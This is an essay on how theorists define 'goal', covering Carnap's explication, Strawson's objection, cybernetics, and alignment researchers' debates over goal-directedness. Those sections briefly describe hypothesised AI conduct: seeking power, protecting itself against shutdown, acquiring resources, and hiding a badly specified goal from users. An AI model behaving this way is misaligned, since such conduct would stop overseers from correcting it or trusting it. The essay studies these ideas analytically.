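# Technical definitions of "goal": stipulated meanings in theories of agency

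## Reporting what a word means and deciding what it will mean

A technical definition of "goal" fixes what the word will mean within a particular theory of agency, a theory of what it takes for a person, an animal or a machine to act. Such theories need a word for what an agent acts towards, and "goal" is the obvious candidate. Since the 1940s, engineers, biologists, philosophers and artificial intelligence researchers have used it for quite different things, including a temperature that a device holds steady, an endpoint encoded in an animal's genes and a set of numbers that an agent's choices maximise. Often the theorist chooses a meaning and asks readers to accept it for the length of the work, without claiming that ordinary speakers use the word that way. Philosophers call this a stipulative definition, and readers have to judge it by different standards from a dictionary entry.

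The difference is clear in disputes over simple devices. Suppose an engineer and her neighbour are looking at a wall thermostat set to 20 degrees. It turns the heating on when the room cools below 20 and off when the room warms past 20. The engineer says the thermostat has a goal, which is a room at 20 degrees. Her neighbour says only the person who set it has a goal. Yet both expect the heating to come on if somebody opens a window, both think the thermostat feels and wants nothing, and both know who set it and why. Further tests of the thermostat won't settle their disagreement, because they already agree on what the tests would show.

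The two can find out what they still disagree about by describing the thermostat without the words "goal", "aim" or "purpose". Their descriptions match, so they disagree only about whether to call this sort of thing a goal. By contrast, they could use a thermometer to settle a disagreement about whether the heating can hold 20 degrees with the window open in January. John Locke complained three centuries ago that words without a fixed meaning get in the way of knowledge. Philosophy Pages' *Definition and Meaning*, an online primer in logic, likewise notes that an unnoticed ambiguity can prolong a needless controversy.

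Some philosophers would reject this diagnosis. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, explores the view that goal-directedness is a real property of certain complex systems, one that a purely mechanical description leaves out. On that view, the engineer and her neighbour have not yet agreed on every fact, because whether the thermostat has this property is a further fact. They would then be looking for what philosophers call a real definition, which describes a thing rather than the meaning of a word, as a chemist does after finding out what gold is. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, is more doubtful. He observes that the main parties to the twentieth-century debate assumed that goal-directedness is a natural kind, a grouping that exists in nature whether or not anyone names it, although biologists seldom use "goal-directed" as a technical term. Whether goal-directedness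 is real in this sense is a fair question, but a theorist who merely stipulates a meaning can leave it open.

### Kinds of definition

A lexical definition, the kind found mostly in dictionaries, reports how people already use a word. A stipulative definition assigns a word a meaning for a given purpose and makes no claim about how others use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) gives the example of "raimex", a made-up word for a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. Once a writer has stipulated that meaning, it is certain that raimexes are rational, without any need to examine one.

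A precising definition starts from a word's existing meaning and makes it more exact. Swartz (1997), in *Definitions, Dictionaries, and Meanings*, recounts how Iowa's air-pollution commissioners had to decide what the state would count as an "objectionable odor". They settled on a smell that lasts more than three hours, occurs more than once in three months and offends 30% of at least 30 randomly selected residents. The commissioners kept the rough meaning people already knew and added numbers to it.

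An operational definition defines a term by the test or measurement that decides whether it applies. For example, a psychologist might define "intelligence" as nothing more than a score on one particular test, or an experimenter might define a rat's "goal" as whichever arm of a maze it enters on at least eight trials in ten. The physicist Percy Bridgman promoted such definitions in 1927 and later regretted it. Swartz explains why. If one laboratory defines "goal" by a maze result and another by a count of lever presses, they are not studying the same thing, and neither can show that the other's method is inaccurate. This is a serious objection to treating the test as the whole meaning of the word, but a much weaker one to using the maze as a fallible sign of something else.

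A theoretical definition gives a term its place in a wider theory, so anyone who accepts the definition also accepts at least part of the theory. Newton's definition of "mass" is the standard example. Biology has a theoretical definition of "goal" too. According to Okasha, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr held that a goal-directed process has an endpoint and that an evolved program, chiefly a genetic one, guides the process towards it. A reader who doubts that genes contain anything much like a program cannot simply adopt Mayr's usage.

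A single definition can both report what a word means and decide what it will mean. Hitchcock's practical guide *Definition* cites a cancer-research group that defined "fruit" for its own volume. In one sentence, the group based its wording on food guides from several countries, fixed one meaning for its readers and recommended that meaning to other epidemiologists. Rudolf Carnap's "explication", which replaces a vague concept with a more exact one similar enough to be used in its place, is also part report and part decision.

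The mixture matters because only the reporting part can be wrong. In Hitchcock's account, a lexical definition is a hypothesis about usage, and usage can refute it. He tests several dictionary definitions of "clock" this way. One specifies an instrument that people do not carry about, but people do carry travel alarm clocks. Another covers any mechanical or electrical device that shows the hours and minutes, which would include wristwatches, but English speakers do not call those clocks. Similarly, somebody who reports that the French word *fastidieux* means "fastidious" is mistaken, because French speakers use it to mean "tedious".

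Suppose instead that a writer announces, "In this essay *fastidieux* will mean 'fastidious'." French readers may find this perverse, but they cannot call it false, because the writer is committing to a usage and asking the reader to accept it, and commitments and requests are neither true nor false. Philosophy Pages calls a stipulative definition "always correct", but Hitchcock's wording is better. "Correct" suggests that there was something to get right, and a stipulation can still be unwise, confusing or useless.

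Many claims related to a stipulation are still true or false. Whether a given author made the stipulation is a matter of record. Once "goal" has a stipulated meaning, saying that a particular thermostat has a goal in that sense is also a factual claim, and it may well be false if the thermostat's switch has rusted shut.

Most writers on definition allow authors to stipulate a meaning for an existing word, as authors often do, though Philosophy Pages confines the term "stipulative" to completely new words. Swartz imagines a philosophy text that uses "entails" only for logical consequence and sets aside the sense in which a bout of flu entails a few days in bed. Hitchcock allows this because authors have the right to say how readers should take the words in their own work, though not to dictate anyone else's usage. Reusing a word like "goal" also gives readers a rough idea of the topic from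 the start, which an invented word would not. But the word's familiarity makes the stipulation hard to keep. Swartz warns that authors who restrict a word such as "intention" or "freedom" sometimes slip back to its ordinary sense within a few pages, and an argument that depends on such a slip commits the fallacy of equivocation.

### What people mean by "goal"

The risk is greater with "goal" than with "clock", because "goal" already has several everyday meanings. People use it for an aim that somebody consciously holds, a target that somebody else has set, a biological function, and an outcome that behaviour tends towards. A climber who wants to reach a summit and keeps finding ways round the obstacles has a goal in both the first and last senses, so nobody needs to choose between them, but other cases do require a choice.

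Many philosophers treat the conscious aim as the central sense of "goal". The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel called this the intentional view. He saw its appeal, since it holds that a climber's present intention causes her steps, so no future event has to cause a present one. He rejected it as a general account because it leaves no room for the goals of machines, organs or organisms without beliefs. Andrew Woodfield, who defended the view, replied that people extend the word by analogy to anything with an inner state enough like wanting. Nagel answered that a tadpole's development into a frog seemed clearly goal-directed, yet he could find nothing in its genetic material that resembles a desire. Okasha agrees with Nagel about tadpoles but adds that Woodfield may still be right about how people use the word, which could involve some anthropomorphism.

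A person or thing can have a goal that someone else set, even with no interest in reaching it. A salesman has a quarterly goal even if he has stopped caring about it, and a thermostat has a goal in this sense because a householder turned the dial. Such a goal can also differ from what the thing actually does. Tugby borrows an example from Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener, two founders of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback), in which a weapon's workings direct it at innocent people, contrary to its designer's intentions. What counts as the weapon's goal depends on whether the question is about the designer's plan or the weapon's behaviour.

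Biological "function" seems close in meaning to "goal", and in many sentences the two are interchangeable. Attracting mates, for example, is both the function and the goal of a bird's courtship dance. But Okasha points out that we can sensibly ask what a stag's antlers are for, though not what their goal is, because antlers do not do anything of the right sort. Function and goal can also differ for a behaviour. Some freshwater plankton rise and sink during the day, which keeps the light around them roughly constant. The philosopher Larry Wright called constant light the goal of the movement and a steady oxygen supply its function. Okasha corrects the biology, since the benefit is more likely to be escape from predators, but he accepts that a behaviour can aim at one thing and owe its survival value to another that merely accompanies it.

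The remaining sense of "goal" is the outcome towards which behaviour tends, regardless of who, if anyone, intended it or what good it does. Nagel's model case was the human body keeping the water content of the blood at about 90%. This sense is too broad, because it also covers a marble rolling down the side of a bowl, which tends towards the bottom. Nagel had to add a further condition to his theory to exclude the marble.

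In the quarrel over the thermostat, the engineer uses "goal" in the last sense and her neighbour uses it in the first. Other English speakers would recognise both uses, so appealing to what the word "really" means doesn't settle the quarrel.

### Two requirements on a definition

A theorist who stipulates a meaning avoids that deadlock, but cannot stipulate just anything. Logicians ask that a definition meet two requirements, and both presuppose a language that existed before the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the ground language. Here it is called L, and L⁺ is the larger language formed by adding the new word and its definition.

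- **Eliminability:** for every sentence of L⁺ there is a sentence of L that is provably equivalent to it in L⁺. A reader can therefore rewrite any sentence that contains the defined word without using the word.
- **Conservativeness:** every sentence of L that is provable in L⁺ is already provable in L. The definition proves nothing new in the old vocabulary.

The language L must not already contain the defined word. English already contains "goal", so a theorist who reuses it has to treat the stipulated "goal" as a new word with the same spelling.

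A definition that passes can be built from a proposal by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett. Bennett, in *Cognitive ethology*, begins with an animal so situated and constructed that if it soon does some action *a*, it will shortly afterwards be in condition G. He says for short that the animal is *a*/G. A hungry cat within reach of a mouse is killing/eating. Teleological explanation, the explanation of behaviour by its end, then applies where a reliable generalisation holds, and one can write that generalisation as a definition:

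*x* has goal G =df for every action *a*, whenever *x* is *a*/G and is physically able to do *a*, *x* does *a*.

(The sign "=df" means "is by definition".) The word "goal" is eliminable because the right-hand side describes circumstances, abilities and actions without using it. "The cat has eating as its goal" becomes "whenever doing something would soon lead to the cat's eating, and the cat can do it, the cat does it". The definition is also conservative, because it only gives a short name to a condition that L could already express. Any proof about cats that uses the short name would still reach the same conclusion if the long version replaced it throughout.

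A definition can pass both logical tests and still not be sensible. Read strictly, this definition gives a stone every possible goal, because a stone can do nothing and so never fails to do what it could. Bennett had animals and similar systems in mind, and a reliable generalisation about what they do presumably requires that they do something, which would exclude a stone.

A theorist might define "goal" with two sentences, "Anything that restores a quantity to a set value after a disturbance has a goal" and "Whatever has a goal resists being switched off." Together they imply that anything that restores a quantity to a set value after a disturbance resists being switched off. The definition fails conservativeness because this claim doesn't use the word "goal" and nobody could prove it before the definition was introduced. The claim is also false, since a thermostat does nothing to stop a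 householder from cutting the power.

The second sentence does no such harm on its own, because a logician could make it true by letting "goal" apply to nothing. Together, the two sentences make a factual claim, because the first settles which things have goals and the second attributes further behaviour to all of them. The theorist has two honest ways to fix this. One is to define a goal-haver as something that both restores a quantity and resists being switched off. The thermostat then has no goal, and "whatever has a goal resists being switched off" is true but trivial. The other is to keep only the first sentence as the definition and propose the second as a hypothesis, which the thermostat refutes.

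Whether a definition is conservative depends on the ground language, L. If L already included a theory from which one could prove that all such regulators resist being switched off, the same two sentences would add nothing, and the fault would be in the theory.

The word "the" can introduce an unproved assumption into a definition. Suppose a theorist defines the goal of a system as the outcome towards which its behaviour tends. In standard logic, this definition is legitimate only if one can first prove that every system has exactly one such outcome. A thermostat on an oil-fired boiler tends to keep the room at 20 degrees and also tends to empty the tank. By the definition, each outcome is the goal, so the warm room and the empty tank are the same thing. Swartz derives a similar absurdity in arithmetic from a seemingly harmless rule for combining fractions by adding the tops and adding the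 bottoms. Combining 1/1 with 2/3 gives 3/4. But 1/1 equals 2/2, and combining 2/2 with 2/3 gives 4/5, so 3/4 equals 4/5.

Failures of eliminability are usually easier to spot. Given the definition "A goal is whatever a goal-directed system pursues", the reader can't replace the word "goal" unless the author has explained "goal-directed" and "pursues" independently.

### Three cases

A few simple cases are enough to distinguish the technical definitions of "goal". One is the thermostat, which reliably brings about an outcome but contains nothing that resembles a mind.

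*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes a mouse at the centre of a small grid, with cheese equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse sees where the cheese is and goes to it every time, which seems a clear case of pursuing a goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes a variant with no cheese in the grid. The mouse may still be looking for cheese, but its search now looks exactly like aimless wandering, so a definition based only on behaviour has trouble telling the two apart.

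The last case dates from 1963, when the philosopher Israel Scheffler described a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. Most people would say without hesitation that the cat is after a mouse, even though it catches nothing and so there is no outcome from which to infer its goal. Tugby, retelling the story, notes that the crouching is equally consistent with the cat trying to catch a bird.

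## How to judge a definition that cannot be false

A theorist can define "goal" so that the cat at the empty mousehole has none. The definition cannot be false, but most readers would say the cat has a goal, and they may fairly ask what they gain by giving that up. Discussions of that question usually start from Rudolf Carnap's account of explication, in the opening chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). Carnap wanted to say what would make an exact concept a good replacement for an everyday one before he replaced everyday talk of probability.

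Carnap called the vague concept the explicandum and the exact concept that replaces it the explicatum. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication*, he held that an explicatum should be similar to the explicandum, exact, fruitful and simple.

Carnap's example of the fish shows how much similarity he was willing to give up. In older everyday speech, "fish" meant roughly any animal that lives in water, including whales. Zoologists use a narrower concept, which Carnap called *piscis*. It covers only cold-blooded vertebrates that live in water and have gills throughout life. Animals that meet these conditions have much more in common than animals that merely live in water, so zoologists can make many more generalisations about them. In Carnap's view, the zoologists had changed a rule of language because of what they had discovered about animals, rather than corrected a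 factual error about whales.

Carnap called a concept fruitful if it is useful for stating universal truths, which are empirical laws in a science like zoology and theorems in logic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he never explained how to count them. "Thermostats correct for an open window" and "thermostats correct for an open window on Tuesdays" are two universal statements, and adding other days and months produces more. Carnap ranked simplicity below his other requirements.

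He didn't define exactness either, but he liked a proposal by the Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess. Roughly, one expression is more precise than another if it allows some but not all of the other's interpretations and no new ones. Everyday "goal" can mean an aim, a target, a function or a tendency, so a theorist who keeps only the tendency makes the word more precise. Redefining "goal" as a table of numbers makes the word exact but, by Naess's test, no more precise, because ordinary speakers never meant that by it.

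Similarity is the most disputed of the four requirements. On one reading, the old and new concepts should apply to mostly the same things. The International Astronomical Union's 2006 definition of "planet" does well by this standard. It requires a body to orbit the Sun, to be nearly round under its own gravity and to have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. It excluded only Pluto from the nine bodies that people had called planets.

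W. V. Quine preferred to ask whether the new concept could serve the purposes of the old one. Mathematicians use the ordered pair (*x*, *y*) to keep track of which item comes first, and they need it only to guarantee that if (*x*, *y*) = (*z*, *w*), then *x* = *z* and *y* = *w*. Kazimierz Kuratowski defined the pair as the set {{*x*}, {*x*, *y*}}. On his definition, (1, 2) is {{1}, {1, 2}} and (2, 1) is {{2}, {1, 2}}, which are different sets. Quine didn't count it against the definition that a pair of map coordinates doesn't look much like a set of sets. Someone who explicates "goal" this way has to say which purposes the word must still serve, such as helping people predict what an animal will do when something blocks its way.

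Exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity are virtues in any new term, including a made-up one like "raimex", but an explication must also be similar to the old concept. Stipulating that "goal" means the reading on a barometer breaks no rule, but it doesn't explicate anything. An explicator must first make the old concept as clear as possible, which Carnap did by separating senses, giving examples and counterexamples, and naming near-synonyms. For "goal", that would mean setting aside the football sense, giving the cat as an example and the marble in the bowl as a counterexample, and suggesting "aim" as a near-synonym. The resulting definition still can't be correct in the way a dictionary entry can, only better or worse for some purpose, because a vague concept has no exact boundary for the new one to match.

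### Strawson's objection

In 1963 the Oxford philosopher Peter Strawson objected that explication leaves philosophical questions unanswered. His argument has four steps:

1. Someone asks a philosophical question in ordinary words, and what puzzles her is the ordinary concept that those words express.
2. Only a statement about that concept can answer her question.
3. The explicatum is a different concept, because the explicator has deliberately changed the old one.
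4. So a statement about the explicatum, however exact and however true, does not answer her question.

Strawson wrote that to give rules for a scientific concept to someone puzzled by an everyday one "is not to solve the typical philosophical problem, but to change the subject". He compared it to handing a physiology textbook to a man who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart.

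Strawson made a second argument in response to people who say that the new concept need not replace the old one. To show that an explication is worth having, its author must explain how the new concept relates to the old one. But this requires a firm grasp of the old concept, and an author who has that seems to have little need for the new one.

Carnap replied by comparing languages to tools. Ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many purposes, but a bacteriologist who needs tissue cut thin enough for a microscope uses a microtome. In doing so, she isn't evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife properly. This is a good answer for anyone who needs a language for a specific task, but it is not much help to someone who wanted to understand ordinary language. As for the second argument, Carnap had already written in 1950 that the explicandum needs to be only "practically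 clear" before the work starts, which seems enough. People can sort most animals from most plants without a definition of either, and can then check whether a biologist's definition agrees with that sorting.

Whether Strawson's objection succeeds therefore depends on the question being asked. Suppose a visitor asks whether a warehouse robot that carries boxes to a shelf really wants to reach the shelf. The engineer says it does, because in her theory a system wants whatever outcome it keeps returning to after a disturbance. The visitor could already see that the robot keeps heading for the shelf. He was asking whether anything in it resembles his own wanting, and he still doesn't know, so all four of Strawson's steps hold in this case.

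Suppose the visitor asks instead whether the robot will get around a crate left in the aisle. He might phrase this as "Will it still pursue its goal?", but the same events would answer his question if he left out the word "goal". The second step fails because he is asking about the robot's behavior rather than a concept. The engineer may use whatever definition of "goal" helps her predict the robot's path, and what the robot does at the crate will show whether her prediction was right.

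Once the engineer separates the senses of "want", the visitor may find that he meant only one of them, and that his question has an answer in that sense. Or ordinary usage may not settle whether robots want anything, since people formed it without any robots to talk about. People could then decide on a new definition to fill the gap, but they would learn nothing about the robot by doing so.

### Starting from the concept or from the danger

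Between 2018 and 2021, researchers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, debated how to define "goal-directed". They had in mind an argument that very intelligent AI systems will make long-term plans to achieve their goals, so a system with even slightly wrong goals will end up working against people. One of these researchers, Rohin Shah, wanted to know which systems the argument applied to. His essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018) examined the term through cases.

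One case is a pair of programs that play noughts and crosses. The first works out its best move by looking ahead through every possible reply, and the second looks up its move in a giant table. They play identically, yet Shah felt that only the first was trying to win. If somebody reverses the rules so that three in a row loses, the first program still plays perfectly, while the second keeps using its old table and loses to any half-competent opponent. Shah concluded that calling an agent goal-directed means claiming that there is some goal for which one can predict what the agent will do in new situations by working out what would best achieve that goal.

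He knew that this was incomplete. An agent that always picks the action whose name comes first in the alphabet is just as predictable, but he didn't want "choose actions that start with A" or "follow this particular table" to count as a goal. He admitted that he had no theory that would exclude them.

Shah also considered defining a goal-directed agent as one that gathers power and resources, but he treated this as a likely consequence of having goals instead. He was right to leave it out of the definition, because including it would make "goal-directed AI systems seek power" true but trivial. He suspected that people already did something similar in conversation, describing any system they didn't understand as pursuing a goal because they had no better way to predict it, and then taking that description as evidence that it would seek power.

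A commenter asked who had made the argument Shah was examining. Shah replied that he had looked briefly for a good citation and found none. Because there was no agreed statement of the argument, it was harder to choose a definition to suit it.

In January 2021 another alignment researcher, Adam Shimi, published a literature review with co-authors that turned such intuitions into tests. They borrowed from the researcher Vanessa Kosoy the idea that intuitions are to philosophy what experimental data are to science, so that a definition should agree with them in the plain cases and needs a good excuse when it doesn't. They arrived at five tests:

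- Not every utility function, or assignment of numbers to outcomes, may count as a goal, because any behaviour at all maximises some utility function.
- The more goal-directed a system is, the more one should gain by predicting it from its goal and not from its mechanism.
- More goal-directed systems should adapt better when their surroundings change.
- They should also take account of consequences further in the future.
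- They should pursue their goals more efficiently, though beyond some minimum it should not matter how often they succeed.

The reviewers did not claim to share all the intuitions behind these tests. They also noticed that the requirement to look far ahead came almost entirely from writers on AI risk. Psychologists will call a rat goal-directed when it wants the food in front of it. So this test comes from worries about a particular kind of machine rather than from ordinary usage, or even scientific usage in general.

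After reading a draft, Shah thought the discussion of how people use goals to explain behaviour was a reasonable account of what they mean by "goal". But he wanted a definition for thinking about AI risk, and he doubted that one built on this account would tell him much about it. His worry that an ordinary concept might not answer a technical question is close to the reverse of Strawson's objection that exact concepts don't answer questions asked in ordinary words.

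A theorist can start from the concept or from the argument the concept is needed for. Shimi called the second option the backward approach, and he argued against it the day after the review appeared. He had tried it on Stephen Omohundro's argument that almost any goal gives an AI system reason to improve itself, protect itself and acquire resources. When he looked for the property that this argument depends on, he found only that a goal-directed system tries to get better at achieving its goals, which was the intuitive notion he had started with. He proposed to define the concept first, test the definition against intuitions, and only then apply it to arguments about risk.

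Daniel Kokotajlo, whose earlier comment had prompted the post, worried that the middle step would throw out definitions that served the risk arguments well. He thought intuitions should guide the search for a definition, but that a conflict with them should not be enough to rule one out. Shimi agreed and said he would accept a definition that violated some intuitions if it fitted the arguments.

Another commenter doubted that there was any fundamental property to find. The commenter thought agency was a loose cluster of traits, like "table" or "democracy", which nobody has formally defined, and that researchers should work out which traits make an AI system dangerous and study those. The commenter added that the two approaches were hardly distinct, because intuitions about superintelligent machines already include ideas about danger. Shimi conceded that his distinction was shaky. He still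 believed in a core concept of goal-directedness that could be adapted to different uses, and he thought it would be quicker to find the core first.

By August 2021 he had written that he was wrong to reject the backward approach, which starts from applications. Working this way, he could list constraints on a definition. One was that a system with little goal-directedness should not seek resources or protect itself at all, so high goal-directedness is necessary for such behaviour but not sufficient.

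If a theorist can meet this constraint with a definition that doesn't mention resources or self-protection, it is a real finding that systems outside the definition lack those tendencies, and the concept is fruitful in Carnap's sense. Shimi's worry that the risk arguments only lead back to the intuitive notion was fair, but he made more progress when he asked which systems the arguments have to cover than when he asked what they imply about goals.

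Other writers gave only a short definition. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) took "goal-directed" to mean "consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely" and disputed Shah's conclusions about advanced AI. Her definition would include the thermostat if applied to devices in general, so a system can meet it and still be harmless.

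### AlphaGo against AlphaZero

Shimi had already revised one definition in public. In his post *Focus* (2020), he accepted the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that a system has a goal if treating it as though it had one yields good predictions. He objected to the further assumption, which some people make, that the prediction must be that the system will succeed. They say that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, has the goal of winning because one can predict that it will win.

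But DeepMind later built AlphaZero, which consistently beats AlphaGo at Go. By the definition, AlphaGo no longer has the goal of winning when it plays AlphaZero, although it chooses its moves exactly as before. Shimi found this absurd, since a bad Go player seems to be trying to win just as much as a good one.

In his newsletter summary of the post, Shah described the rejected definition differently. In his version, a system is goal-directed if it follows the optimal policy for some simple reward function, meaning that no other rule for choosing actions would earn more reward. AlphaGo is a counterexample to both versions. If having a goal means that one can predict success, AlphaGo has a goal when it plays weak opponents but not when it plays AlphaZero. Under Shah's version, AlphaGo never had the goal of winning, even when it beat Lee Sedol, because its play was not optimal.

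Shimi proposed to measure how hard a system is trying, which he called its focus. A goal *G* is a set of states, such as all the board positions in which the system has won. A policy *π* is a rule that gives the system's action in each state. To find how focused *π* is on *G*, one proceeds as follows:

1. Define a reward of 1 for every state in *G* and 0 for every other state.
2. Collect the policies that reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, can produce from this reward. Include the policies that come from little training or from stopping partway. Call the whole set Pol(*G*).
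3. Choose a measure of the distance *d* between policies. For policies without randomness, Shimi suggested counting the states in which they choose different actions.
4. Make focus inversely proportional to the distance from *π* to the set:

focus(*π*, *G*) ∝ 1 / *d*(*π*, Pol(*G*)).

Suppose one player differs from the nearest policy in Pol(*G*) in 2 positions, and another differs from the policy nearest to it in 8. The first player has four times as much focus. A policy inside the set has the greatest possible focus, however often it loses. A weak player trained only briefly to win is inside the set, so losing to AlphaZero no longer counts against it.

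It is hard to say how much training a policy must have had to belong to the set. If no training is required, every policy belongs, because one can choose any policy as the starting point and leave it untrained. Everything then counts as fully focused on every goal. Shimi suggested that training should update the value of every state at least once. Joe Collman pointed out in the comments that a program that had visited every position in Go would be an extremely strong player, so the definition would again require competence. He added that the condition would be too weak if indirect updates were enough. Shimi dropped the condition and said he had no decent alternative.

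Shah objected that the measure penalizes agents that don't yet know their surroundings. Someone who likes sweet things might try an unfamiliar fruit and find it bitter. A policy based on having tried everything would avoid the fruit, so the taster gets a lower score for a reasonable guess. Shimi answered that the taster would still score well if such mistakes were rare, though he granted that the objection limited the measure's usefulness.

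Some goals are also too easy for a system to be focused on. Every policy is fully focused on the goal that contains all possible states, since it cannot fail to reach one of them. More generally, adding states to a goal never lowers a system's focus on it. In Collman's example, a system that is only trying to fetch him bananas also counts as fully focused on "fetch me bananas or beat me at chess". Shimi proposed weighting focus in inverse proportion to the size of the goal, so that a high score on a broad goal would count for less.

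Michele Campolo described a long row of squares in which an agent can step forward or return to the start. One agent has learned to reach square *k* and another to reach the square after it. They act differently only at square *k*, so in a very long row each is almost perfectly focused on the other's goal. Shimi thought it might be impossible to tell the two goals apart by observing behaviour. For many purposes this wouldn't matter, but if the further square is over the edge of a cliff, a safety engineer needs a measure that distinguishes the two goals.

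In 2020, Shimi rejected the original definition on the basis of ordinary usage, because of how it seemed to him to describe a losing player. His argument from theoretical purpose, which concerned risk, came a year later in his list of applications. He wrote that for almost every real-world task, nobody has built an optimal policy or is likely to soon, so a theory that covers only optimal systems would overlook the competent ones that people do build. Usage and purpose both count against the old definition, so the AlphaGo example cannot show which should take priority when they conflict.

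The later objections had different grounds. The bitter fruit objection appeals to how people judge someone who is trying. The objection to the all-inclusive goal has little to do with usage, since a measure that gives every system the top score would be useless to a theorist whatever people ordinarily say. Appeals to usage did not always succeed, either. Gordon Seidoh Worley commented that a full agent must know what it is trying to do. Shimi agreed that this might be true of agents, but he kept "goal-directed" for systems that need not know it.

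### Agents that do what an overseer approves of

Usage and purpose conflict over a design by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In *Approval directed agents*, he imagines a human, Hugh, and an AI agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed agent would instead take the action with the best expected outcome. In chess, it would make the moves most likely to win, while Arthur would make the moves that Hugh would think were good.

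Christiano offered this as an alternative to goal-directed behaviour for safety reasons. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur will act half-heartedly and Hugh will probably notice. But a machine with a badly specified goal has a reason to hide the problem from its users.

Shah's essay originally treated an agent as goal-directed if it searches possible actions and picks the one that scores highest on some measure of goodness. A reader pointed out that expected approval is such a measure, so Arthur would qualify. Shah had not intended that and weakened the sentence. He reasoned that an assistant which helps him with one project, and switches to another as soon as he does, is directed at whatever he wants rather than at the first project. He also expected such an assistant to lack some of the usual reasons to seek resources or protect itself. He conceded that "goal-directed"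 might be the wrong name for the property he had in mind.

A second commenter objected to the exclusion because "do what this other agent likes" sounds like a goal, and a definition that allows every goal except that one seems ad hoc. This commenter was happy to exclude the agent that chooses actions beginning with "A", because the names of actions are arbitrary, but did not think Hugh's approval was arbitrary. Shah came to agree and said he would no longer call approval-directed agents "not goal-directed", though he still thought it important whether an agent pursues its own goals or someone else's. Shimi nevertheless kept a milder form of the exclusion. In his August 2021 list, an approval-directed agent had to count as less goal-directed than a pure maximiser, although he admitted that he couldn't explain convincingly why.

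Ordinary usage favours the second commenter. Anyone would say that a courtier who thinks only of pleasing the king has a goal. But a safety researcher sorts systems by what they are likely to do, and may have good reason to put Arthur and the pure maximiser in different classes, regardless of how we describe courtiers. So far, the dispute resembles the one over the thermostat, and using a separate word for each meaning would end it.

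A definition of "goal" would not settle how Arthur behaves. If Hugh would approve of acquiring more computers, Arthur will try to acquire them, whether or not anybody calls that a goal. Christiano acknowledged that an agent that looks for the highest rating may find actions that Hugh rates highly only because he has misunderstood them. Arthur might also adopt goals internally, for instance by running a calculation because it will help him to predict Hugh. Christiano answered that Arthur could choose each internal step by Hugh's approval too, down to the level where a program simply executes its next instruction. He thought the most important open question was probably whether anyone could build an intelligent agent this way without goal-directed behaviour returning.

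## Goals as outcomes a system keeps returning to

Christiano's Arthur compares possible actions and picks one, but the founders of cybernetics wanted a meaning of "goal" that would cover machines not much more sophisticated than a thermostat, which doesn't compare actions. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, this work led to a short essay they wrote with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth.

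In that essay, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, arrived at their definitions by dividing behaviour into narrower and narrower classes:

- **Behaviour** is any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings.
- Behaviour is **active** if the object itself supplies the energy for what it does. A thrown stone's flight is passive.
- Active behaviour is **purposeful** if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event.
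- Purposeful behaviour is **teleological** if the object's error controls it. The error is the difference between the object's present state and the final state that an observer interprets as its purpose. Engineers call this kind of control negative feedback.

A torpedo that steers towards its target is purposeful by this definition. A clock isn't, because its hands don't move towards any particular final condition. A frog striking at a fly is purposeful, but Rosenblueth and colleagues classed the strike as non-teleological because the frog moves too fast to correct its aim mid-strike. Confusingly, they also wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. They presumably meant that the frog needs a signal from the fly before the strike, though not during it.

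A wall thermostat set to 20 degrees, though not an example they discussed, shows simply how the loop works. The thermostat and boiler have to count as one object, since the thermostat alone supplies no heat. Suppose an open window cools the room by 1 degree every five minutes, and the boiler adds 2 degrees in the same time when it runs. The room starts at 20.5 degrees with the boiler off.

1. Over five minutes, the room cools to 19.5.
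2. The thermostat measures 19.5 and compares it with 20. The error is 20 − 19.5 = 0.5.
3. Because the room is too cold, the switch closes and the boiler starts.
4. Over the next five minutes, the boiler adds 2 degrees and the window takes away 1, so the room warms to 20.5.
5. The thermostat measures again. The error is now 20 − 20.5 = −0.5, so the switch opens, the boiler stops and the room starts to cool again.

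The room stays within half a degree of 20 degrees while the window is open. With the boiler off, it would have fallen to 15.5 degrees after 25 minutes. The feedback is negative because the heating opposes the error. If an electrician reversed the switch, the boiler would turn off when the room was cold, and the room would get even colder.

Feedback can also overcorrect. If this thermostat responded to each temperature five minutes late, the room would swing between 18.5 and 21.5, three times as widely as before. Rosenblueth and colleagues described a machine that chases a moving light, overshoots it by more each time and finally misses. They were struck by how much its movement resembled that of patients with disease of the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they lift a glass of water to their mouths, and they suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control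 feedback in voluntary movement. This definition is fruitful in something like Carnap's sense because it led from a machine to a hypothesis about the brain, whatever people ordinarily mean by "goal".

### Taylor's objections

The October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science* printed criticisms by the philosopher Richard Taylor, a reply and his rejoinder.

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, pointed out that by the essay's definition a perfectly static object "behaves" if the things around it are moving. This use of the word is odd, but it doesn't undermine the theory. A static object supplies no energy, so under the theory it isn't active and can't have a goal.

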